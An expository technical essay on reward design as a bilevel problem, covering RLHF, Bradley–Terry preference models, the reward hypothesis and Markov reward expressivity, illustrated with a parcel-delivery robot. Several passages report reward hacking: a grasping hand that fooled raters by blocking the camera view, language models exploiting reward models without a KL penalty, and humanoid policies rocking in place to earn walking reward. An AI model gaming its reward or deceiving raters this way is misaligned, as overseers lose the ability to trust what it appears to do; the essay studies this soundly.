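# Reward design as a bilevel problem: does utility or preference feedback specify the intended policy?

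## What it means for feedback to specify a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and reward design means choosing the rule that produces this number. Designers usually care about the reward only because they hope that a program trained to maximize it will behave as they intend.

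This makes reward design a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another. The designer searches for a good reward, but can judge each one only by working out how a learner would behave under it. The designer also has to convey what good behaviour is. Sometimes a person can score the behaviour, but often they can only watch two attempts and pick the better one. Does either kind of feedback specify the behaviour the designer wants? And what goes wrong when the designer chooses the reward by anticipating the learner's response?

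### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a front desk. It can cross the crowded lobby in two steps or take an empty service passage in four.

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is), a set of actions (where it can go next), the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of ending up in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A robot following a policy traces out a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

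$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so it depends on the environment as well as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The obvious rule of turning the heater on below 70°F may not be optimal, depending on how the room warms and cools.

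Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 10 for arriving and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma=0.9$. Through the lobby, the robot receives the reward on the second step, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Through the passage, it receives the reward on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the optimal policy crosses the lobby. A designer who would rather keep the robot away from people can add a penalty $c$ on the first step into the lobby. This lowers the lobby return to $9-c$, and the passage becomes optimal once $c$ exceeds 1.71. Any penalty above that threshold, whether 2 or 200, gives the same optimal policy, so the designer has a lot of room for error in choosing its size.

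The meaning of "the policy the designer intends" is less obvious. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner that maximises whatever reward Alice writes down. It considers what a task is before asking whether a reward can convey it to Bob. The simplest answer is a single policy, such as always taking the passage. A looser answer is a set of acceptable policies, since Alice may not care which wall of the passage the robot stays close to. The most demanding answer is a ranking of policies, in which the passage is best, the lobby at a crawl is tolerable, and the lobby at full speed is terrible.

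Abel and colleagues motivate the ranking with a small grid that has a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it ranks walking into the fire equally with standing still at the start. The difference between these behaviours matters because training often stops short of the optimum. Ranking the intended policy first is enough if the designer wants only that policy and the learner reliably finds the optimum. A designer with a full ranking in mind also needs the feedback to order the other policies correctly.

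### Scores, comparisons and RLHF

The designer's utility is the designer's own measure of how good the resulting behaviour is. It can differ from the reward. In the robot's case the designer minds about bumping into visitors, while the first version of the reward counted only arrival. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025)

 contains compact definitions of the two main ways of reporting it. Utility feedback is a rating: a person watches a stretch of behaviour and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. Preference feedback is a comparison: the person watches two stretches and reports which is better, or that they are equal.

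Scores carry more information than comparisons because they show how much better one thing is than another, but they are harder to give. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out that people calibrate scores poorly and that scores are more prone to inconsistency between raters. But comparisons can favor the option that raters value less on average. In the paper's example, raters always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but averaged scores would put B first because the raters' valuations of B average 4.

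To get from comparisons to a reward, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{\exp R(\tau_1)}{\exp R(\tau_1)+\exp R(\tau_2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))\big)}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually without discounting, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$. That probability is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when $\tau_1$ leads by 1, and 95% when it leads by 3. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, explains this consequence.

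Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds a training loop on this model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave it the form that later work took up:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward that a reward model (a neural network standing in for human judgement) currently predicts.
2. Cut pairs of short clips from that policy's behaviour and ask a person which clip is better.
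3. Refit the reward model so that the comparisons collected so far come out as probable as possible, and go round again.

Contractors compared clips that lasted one to two seconds, and a typical pair took them three to five seconds. Agents learned most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks the team tried from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious reward to write down. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning.

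The setup is simpler for language models. Lambert describes the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action, with no discounting. Developers start from a model that already writes well and want to keep it that way, so they usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution over replies moves away from that of a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. With the penalty, the policy depends on the starting model and the size of the penalty as well as the reward.

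RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models. Lambert discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where they can check an answer, as in mathematics or code. These rewards are closer to utility feedback, though they measure only what the check can test.

### From intention to policy

The designer expresses an intention through feedback about behaviour, the feedback shapes a reward, and the learner uses the reward to learn a policy. Any of these four stages can fail.

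The people giving feedback may not share a single intention. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard methods treat disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail even when people want different things.

Feedback fails when people cannot see what matters. In one case that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object. This looked the same as reaching for the object, so the raters rewarded it even though it wasn't what they wanted.

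Many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, and they can produce different policies, as the parcel robot shows. Suppose people prefer the passage to the lobby 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the undiscounted totals for the two routes must then differ by 1, so the penalty for entering the lobby is 1. The comparisons don't determine the reward for arriving, because the robot arrives by either route and that reward cancels out. But the learner discounts, so the size of the arrival reward affects which route it chooses. Arrival rewards of 10 and 5 both fit the comparisons perfectly but produce opposite policies. With 10, the lobby returns 9 − 1 = 8 against 7.29 for the passage, so the robot crosses the lobby. With 5, the lobby returns 3.5 against 3.645, so the robot takes the passage.

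Comparing the passage with a robot that never leaves the storeroom would help, but it would take many comparisons. Under the model, people would pick the idle robot about once in 150 times if the reward for arriving is 5, and about once in 22,000 times if it is 10. Real raters make more mistakes than that, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

At the last link, a learner may fail to find high reward, or may find it in behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which language models write and revise reward code, has examples of both. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, a system called Eureka wrote eight rewards for the same goal. After equal amounts of training, the best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never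 succeeded. On a suite of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the suite's own reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable reward, so the reward allows such behaviour and the training algorithm is not to blame. Only two people rated the policies, both of them authors, but rocking in place is clearly not walking.

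In RLHF, the policy also affects the feedback, because it generates the clips that people compare. Since the policy is trained with the reward model, the reward model's mistakes affect which behaviour people see and can correct.

### The bilevel problem

Write $U(\pi)$ for the designer's utility from a policy and $G_r(\tau)$ for the return of a trajectory under reward $r$. The designer's problem is then

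$$\max_{r}\;U(\pi_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_r\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[G_r(\tau)\big]$$

The designer chooses a reward so that the policy that is best for that reward scores well on the designer's utility. The designer's choice of $r$ is the upper level and the learner's choice of $\pi$ is the lower level. In game theory, the designer is the leader, who commits first while anticipating the response, and the learner is the follower. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes the same structure outside machine learning, where governments that want less fertiliser in rivers pay farmers to stay within a set range. The farmers still maximise their own profit, so the payments work only if the government has correctly predicted what the farmers will do.

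If the charge for entering the lobby is exactly 1.71, both routes are optimal and the formula does not determine which one the robot takes. Pujara and Sinha distinguish an optimistic version of the problem, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a pessimistic one, in which it breaks them against the leader. A cautious designer would plan for the pessimistic version and set the charge above 1.71.

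Bilevel problems are hard to solve in general, and most designers work by trial and error. They propose a reward, train a policy, look at the result, and revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that the field jokingly calls this "graduate student descent".

*Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) shows how both kinds of feedback fit the formula. The upper level uses the designer's score of the behaviour directly when one is available. If the designer has only comparisons, the upper level instead measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices. A reward model can predict those choices well without leading to a policy that people like, so the second version is a proxy for the designer's actual problem.

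Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put the question in this form and presented their work as the first bilevel formulation of RLHF. Their central observation was that the reward shapes the policy and the policy generates the outputs being compared, so changing the reward changes the data that people judge. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, reached a similar formulation at about the same time. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends the approach to learners that must also stay within a safety limit. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey other leader–follower methods, including one that reverses the roles, with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower.

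Researchers hold roughly five views on how much of this machinery the problem needs. Some think a reward can fully specify the goal. Others, including Chakraborty and colleagues, treat the reward as a tool and choose it for the policy it produces. A third group treats feedback, and even a reward the designer wrote by hand, as evidence about a goal that remains uncertain. A fourth uses preferences to specify the policy without a separate reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers used comparisons to learn policies directly before they used them to learn rewards. A fifth group argues that the training process determines the policy, so the same reward can yield different behaviour depending on the algorithm, the starting point and the data.

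## The view that a reward can state the whole goal

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. If he is right, every designer's utility has a matching reward, and the designer only has to write that reward and have an agent maximise it.

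There is a good case that a reward can state the whole goal. It describes what to achieve and leaves open how to achieve it. A reward of ten for a delivered parcel makes sense in any building, while a list of turns works in only one. A reward also assigns a value to every policy, including bad ones, so it can guide a learner that never reaches the optimum. Algorithms developed over decades also take rewards as input. *MLREF* (2026), which describes a system for designing rewards with language models, goes further and claims that the choice of reward entirely determines the learned behaviour, because nothing else in the objective is specific to the task. Its own definition of the design problem is more careful, since it makes the policy depend on the environment and the learning algorithm as well.

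For a single deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state), the hypothesis is easy to confirm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a reward of 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for any other. Following the policy therefore earns a total of 0, and any departure from it earns less. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what to do in every state, so the learner has nothing left to work out. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, similarly object to defining goals as behaviour. They start from preferences about what happens and ask exactly which preferences a reward can represent.

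### Five axioms

In this account, a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a set of preferences between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the histories it produces are always preferable to the other's. The axioms are the same whoever holds the preferences, so the holder could be, for example, the parcel robot's designer.

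Completeness requires the designer to compare every pair of options. The designer may be indifferent between a late parcel and a startled visitor, but may not decline to compare them. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which rules out cyclic preferences.

Independence requires the designer's preference between two outcomes to stay the same when each is combined with the same third outcome at the same odds. Suppose the designer prefers the passage to the lobby. If a coin flip decides whether the robot sets out, and on tails it sits in the storeroom with a flat battery, the designer must still prefer "passage on heads" to "lobby on heads", however the coin is weighted.

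Continuity requires that if a quick delivery is better than a slow one, and a slow one is better than an injury, then some gamble between a quick delivery and an injury is exactly as good as a guaranteed slow delivery. The chance of injury in that gamble may be one in a billion, but it can't be zero.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ ranks gambles by their expected utility. That nearly proves the reward hypothesis. Let the reward for each step be the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far, and the rewards add up to the utility. The trouble is that such a reward may depend on everything that has happened. Standard algorithms expect a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference:

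$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Here $t$ is a single step, $t\cdot A$ is that step followed by the gamble $A$, and $\sim$ marks indifference. The discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. The condition is easiest to understand when $\gamma(t)=1$. If two futures are equally likely and an extra step has to go in front of one of them, the designer must be indifferent to which one. With a smaller $\gamma(t)$, the extra step shrinks the difference between the two futures by that factor. It can never reverse their order, so the past does not affect which future is better.

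The proof from here is short. Take $B$ to be the empty history and set its utility to zero. Multiplying out gives

$$u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

where $r(t)$ is the utility of the step on its own. This is the familiar discounted return, built up one step at a time. The converse also holds, so a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formal version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

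Their reward is unique apart from its scale because it has to match the designer's answer about every gamble. The parcel robot's penalty for entering the lobby only had to make the same route best, so 2 and 200 worked equally well.

The theorem also comes with a procedure for building the reward from comparisons alone. It sorts the possible steps, along with each step taken twice, and then finds the gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good as each one. If a step has a utility of −1 and taking it twice has a utility of −1.9, the discount must be 0.9. So comparisons can reveal magnitudes as well as order, provided the designer can compare gambles consistently. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often break the theorem's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of people pursuing it, but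 this is less help to a designer who has to convey the goal through those same human judgements.

Bowling and colleagues use the term "objective goals" for the case where a designer holds the preferences and a separate learner acts. The designer has its own stream of observations, which may include things the learner never sees, and sends the learner a reward with the discounting already applied. If the designer's preferences over these observations satisfy the five axioms, a suitable reward exists, but the theorem does not show that the learner can make good use of it. For example, a designer watching the lobby on camera could penalise the robot for startling visitors even if the robot cannot detect them. The reward would rank the robot's policies correctly, but the robot might struggle to learn from penalties that seem to come at random.

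### Going round in circles

Abel and colleagues start from the behaviour Alice wants and ask whether any Markov reward would lead Bob to it. They consider three kinds of task, which are sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of trajectories of a fixed length. A ranking of trajectories could express "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get partway within twenty". A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if each of them has a higher expected return from the start than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal expected returns. A reward captures a ranking if the returns follow the same order. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

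Their simplest example is a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. In a three-by-three grid with the middle square blocked, the other eight squares form a ring. The robot can move either way from each square, so there are 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies, and the designer accepts two of them.

Suppose every move earns 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, both circuits return 10, but so does shuttling between two squares forever. If clockwise moves earn 2 and counterclockwise moves earn 1, the clockwise circuit returns 20 and the counterclockwise one returns 10. Shuttling that starts with a clockwise move then returns about 15.3, more than the counterclockwise circuit, which is one of the two acceptable policies.

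A better-designed reward won't help. If both circuits achieve the best possible return, both moves must be equally good on every square, because the best return available from a square doesn't depend on how the robot got there. Any mixture of the moves is then optimal too, including shuttling. If one of the circuits falls short of the best possible return, going the other way on some square would improve it. A robot that changes direction only on that square does at least as well as one that completes the circuit, but its policy is unacceptable. The designer wants the robot to keep going in the same direction, which can't be determined from its current square. Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to the fifth axiom.

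Abel and colleagues give a second type of counterexample, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state the robot never reaches. No reward function can separate such policies, but this is less troubling because someone watching the robot couldn't tell them apart either.

Abel and colleagues tested how often rewards can capture a random set of acceptable policies. They used tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, rewards captured only some of the sets, and they captured fewer as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples. But a random set of policies is not much like a task anyone would set, so the experiment can't show how often designers run into the problem.

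Abel and colleagues give a test for whether a suitable reward exists. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. A condition such as "this policy beats that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard linear programming solver can check all the conditions together. The test only needs to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in a single state. On the ring, that means 16 neighbours instead of 254 unacceptable policies. The solver either finds a working reward or proves that none exists. If the reward may take only a limited set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which rules out an efficient general method unless P equals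 NP.

They also tested a constructed reward on their grid with the goal and the fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved at right angles to the direction it needed to go until a slip carried it that way. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The usual reward looks like a reasonable statement of the task, but it made different policies optimal.

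The test requires a full model of the environment, which weakens the claim that a designer can write the reward without knowing the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

### Random policies and difficult rankings

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. Each such set comes from a list of allowed actions for each state. A policy is optimal if it takes only allowed actions, and it can mix them in any proportions. This is because all optimal policies share the same values for each action in each state, so the allowed actions are those with the highest value. A designer can produce any such list by giving allowed actions a reward of 0 and all others a reward of −1.

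Therefore, no Markov reward makes a particular random policy the only optimal one. In Skalse and Abate's example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is always playing rock. Similarly, suppose the parcel robot's designer wants it to use each route half the time so that the floors wear evenly. A lobby penalty of exactly 1.71 makes the two routes equally good, so an even split is optimal, but so is crossing the lobby every time.

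Most of their results concern full rankings of policies, and here they find that Markov rewards miss almost every task in three broad classes:

- *Several objectives.* A single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. It can't judge a robot by whichever is worse, its speed score or its safety score.
- *Aversion to risk.* A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists handle this by bending the utility function so that extra gains count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can bend the return in this way across all conceivable trajectories. It can be possible in a particular environment, but the designer would have to know that environment in detail.
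- *What the learner could do.* "Always be able to return to the start" concerns possibilities, and the robot may never actually go back. Each building has a reward that captures the instruction, but no single reward captures it in every building.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that some of these goals are irrational. Suppose the designer wants the robot to be as fast as possible while keeping its chance of a collision below 10%. A fast plan with a 15% chance breaks this rule, so the designer prefers a slow plan with no risk. But if a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays parked, the fast plan's overall risk drops to 7.5%, and the designer now prefers it, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues point out that such constraints can also make the best way to continue depend on things that might have happened but didn't, which is hard to defend.

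The criticism of the rule is fair, but organisations do write safety limits this way, and calling such a limit incoherent does little to help a designer who has to meet it.

### Three repairs

The most popular fix is to add memory to the state. On the ring, the state can include the direction of the last move. The reward is then 1 for the first move and for every move that continues in the same direction, and 0 for turning back. Both circuits have a return of 10, while turning back once, on the second move, gives 9.1, so this reward solves the task. A reward machine generalizes this approach. It is a small automaton that tracks the learner's progress, so that the reward can depend on the stage as well as the latest step. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example in which a robot receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three office errands in the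 right order.

Memory can also help with risk. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running "stock" of past reward to the state and shows that this lets its method optimise more objectives, such as keeping a total within a set range.

This repair keeps the single reward, but part of the goal is now specified by the state, so the designer has to know what is worth remembering. Keeping the full history would leave out nothing relevant, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With two moves per square, the ring has about a million after 20 steps. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms that let preferences over full histories take a step-by-step form, as a basis for reducing the history to a smaller state.

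Another option is to use several rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each reward a minimum total and accepts any policy that meets all the minimums. For example, no single Markov reward can convey that a learner alternating between two rooms should press a button in exactly one of them. Miura's solution in effect requires the discounted number of presses to be at least 2 and at most 8. With $\gamma=0.9$, this number is 0 for pressing in neither room, 10 for both, and 4.7 or 5.3 for just one, depending on the room. Miura proves that enough rewards can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as the two groups differ in what they actually do.

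The designer may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, but often needs far fewer. The restriction to deterministic policies also matters, because a learner that presses the button half the time in each room scores 5, well within the limits, without doing what the designer asked. More thresholds wouldn't fix this, because any average of acceptable totals also meets every minimum.

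Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use several rewards in strict order of priority. They drop continuity, the axiom that requires a break-even chance of injury, and replace it with "Safety First", which says that any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. No single reward can represent such preferences, so some goals don't fit on one scale. Two rewards can represent them, with the first measuring safety and the second breaking ties. This is difficult to use in practice, because the robot will never leave the storeroom if every trip carries even a tiny risk of hitting someone and staying put carries none.

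A third repair, regularisation, changes the learner by adding a term to its objective that depends on the policy itself. One such term is a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. With this bonus, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities, so choosing uniformly at random among rock, paper and scissors becomes the unique optimum.

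The bonus appears to violate independence, because it makes a random choice worth more than the average of its outcomes. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to randomness that the environment imposes. For the agent's own choices, it uses other axioms, chiefly that the relative odds of two actions should not depend on what else is available. Together these axioms lead to exactly this formula. Including the bonus is then a design decision about whether an agent should value its own ability to choose.

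The designer now has to specify $\beta$ as well as the reward, and the size of the reward also matters. Suppose the parcel robot's only choice is which route to take, and $\beta=1$. A lobby penalty of 2 used to guarantee that the robot took the passage, but now it does so only 57% of the time. A penalty of 200 makes the lobby extremely unlikely but not impossible, because the formula gives every action some probability. Pitis also warns that the axiom about relative odds fails when actions are near-duplicates. If three routes are equally good and two of them are the left and right sides of the same passage, the robot will use the passage two-thirds of the time.

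*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Reward machines and regularised learning can each produce rankings that the other can't. The most expressive formalisms can produce every ranking that the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. They also note that most methods for learning rewards from feedback, including the one Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, assume a Markov reward. Collecting more comparisons won't help these methods capture something that raters care about if a Markov reward can't represent it.

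*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over policies to its meaning. On this account, a reward of 7 means nothing until someone decides how rewards add up and what ranking of policies the totals represent. Abel and Ho list notations that can convey more than a standard Markov reward, including average rewards, risk-sensitive objectives and constraints. The standard reward's great advantage is that it is easy to compute with, and they suggest that researchers may have chosen the rules for adding up rewards with that in mind.

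## The view that a reward is a tool, chosen for the policy it produces

A reward that doesn't describe the goal can still be worth using if a learner trained on it behaves well. On this view, the designer judges a reward only by the policy that training produces.

This view removes one difficulty from the previous section. No Markov reward can make both circuits of the ring acceptable and every other policy unacceptable. But a designer who would accept either circuit can give a reward of 1 for each clockwise move and 0 for anything else, and the robot will go round clockwise. This reward wrongly ranks the counterclockwise circuit last, but that does no harm if the robot learns the clockwise one.

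### The optimal reward problem

Evolution favours animals that reproduce, yet animals also find it rewarding to explore and play. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards evolution ought to build into an animal, and gave a definition that works equally well for a designer and a robot:

$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\;\mathbb E_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

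Here $A$ is a particular learner, $\mathcal R_A$ is the set of rewards it can use, and $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$. The history $h$ records everything that happens while the learner adapts to $E$ using reward $r$. The fitness function $F$ scores the whole history and serves as the designer's utility. The best reward is the one that leads this learner to the highest average score. The formula uses the learner's actual behaviour, including its early mistakes, whereas the bilevel problem in the first section assumed a perfect response. Researchers call this search the optimal reward problem, which is the subject of Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*.

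Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward can never do worse than a reward equal to fitness, as long as that reward is among the candidates. The interesting question is whether the best reward does better.

In one of the 2009 experiments, a learner moved around a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but the learner could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Some beat the best fitness-based reward, and all of those penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, however, the learner did not eat often enough. With unlimited time, the learner could have discovered without a thirst penalty that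 drinking makes eating possible, but it had only 75,000 steps, and the penalty helped it learn sooner.

In a second experiment, with food in boxes, the reward differed even more clearly from fitness. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of each life, so the learner could not raise its fitness during that time. The best reward function still rewarded opening them. Learners with this reward practised opening boxes for the first half of their lives, so they already knew how when the food appeared.

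Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the question to engineering instead of animals. Their learner was a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible.

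The alternative reward combined a term for eating with a novelty term equal to $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The weights chosen by search were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. The results below come from average rates over 200 trials, scaled to 200,000 steps.

| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1,200 |
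| Rewarded only for eating | about 2 |
| Rewarded mostly for novelty | 14,900 |
| Tracks where it has looked, and plans accordingly | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded with the designer's own utility did far worse than chance, probably because it kept returning to the corridor where it had found a worm. The next worm was always somewhere else, but a bird without memory could not learn this. The novelty reward kept the bird moving between corridors, roughly as a bird with memory would.

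Such a reward helps only if the learner has a limitation that the reward can make up for. In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A bird that did not plan at all behaved randomly under any reward. A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead could always find its way to the worm, so the designer's own utility was the best reward. At planning depths between these, the novelty bonus helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give limited agents goals that differ from their own, and that the right difference depends on the limitation.

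### When the designer's own utility is enough

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that unlimited agents have no use for a different reward. Under the assumptions of the bilevel problem this is easy to prove. Suppose the designer's utility is the expected return of some reward $u$, so that $U(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[G_u(\tau)]$. Suppose also that the designer can use $u$ as the reward, and that the learner optimises perfectly in the environment the designer cares about. Then for any other reward $r$,

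$$U(\pi_u)=\max_{\pi}U(\pi)\;\ge\;U(\pi_r)$$

The equality holds because a learner with reward $u$ maximises exactly what the designer wants. The inequality holds because $\pi_r$ is one of the policies the maximum is taken over. Ties do not affect the result, since all policies optimal for $u$ are equally good for the designer.

So a designer needs a different reward only if one of these assumptions fails. The bird example shows what happens when the learner is limited. The same problem arises when a perfect learner trains in the wrong environment, such as when the parcel robot trains in a simulator with an empty lobby.

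The reward may also be costly or restricted. A government that pays farmers to use less fertiliser has to fund the payments, so it prefers small payments that work to large ones that work slightly better. Other designers can reward only what a sensor detects, or only what a Markov reward can represent. In these cases, the designer has to search for the best available reward, taking into account how the learner will respond.

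In the last case, the designer cannot write $u$ down. The proof does not help then, and neither do most methods for solving the bilevel problem, which take the designer's utility as given.

### Differentiating through the learner

If a reward has a few adjustable numbers, a designer can try many combinations, as Singh and colleagues did. If the reward is a neural network with millions of parameters, the designer needs to know which way to adjust them. Chakraborty and colleagues answer this by calculating how the designer's utility changes as the reward changes. Their formulation, PARL, is

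$$\max_{\nu}\;G(\nu)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\rho(\cdot;\,\theta^*(\nu))}\big[U_\nu(\tau)\big]+Z(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_{\theta}V(\nu,\theta)$$

The reward has parameters $\nu$ and the policy has parameters $\theta$. $V(\nu,\theta)$ is the policy's expected return under the reward, and $\rho$ is the distribution of trajectories that the best policy produces. The designer scores each trajectory with $U_\nu(\tau)$, and $Z(\nu)$ can represent the cost of the reward. The score may depend on the reward, as when the designer has only comparisons and tests how well the reward predicts them.

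Changing $\nu$ affects $G$ directly, through the score and the cost, and indirectly, through the policy. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on $\nu$, so differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\nu G=\mathbb E\Big[U_\nu(\tau)\sum_h\nabla_\nu\log\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\nu U_\nu(\tau)\big]+\nabla_\nu Z(\nu)$$

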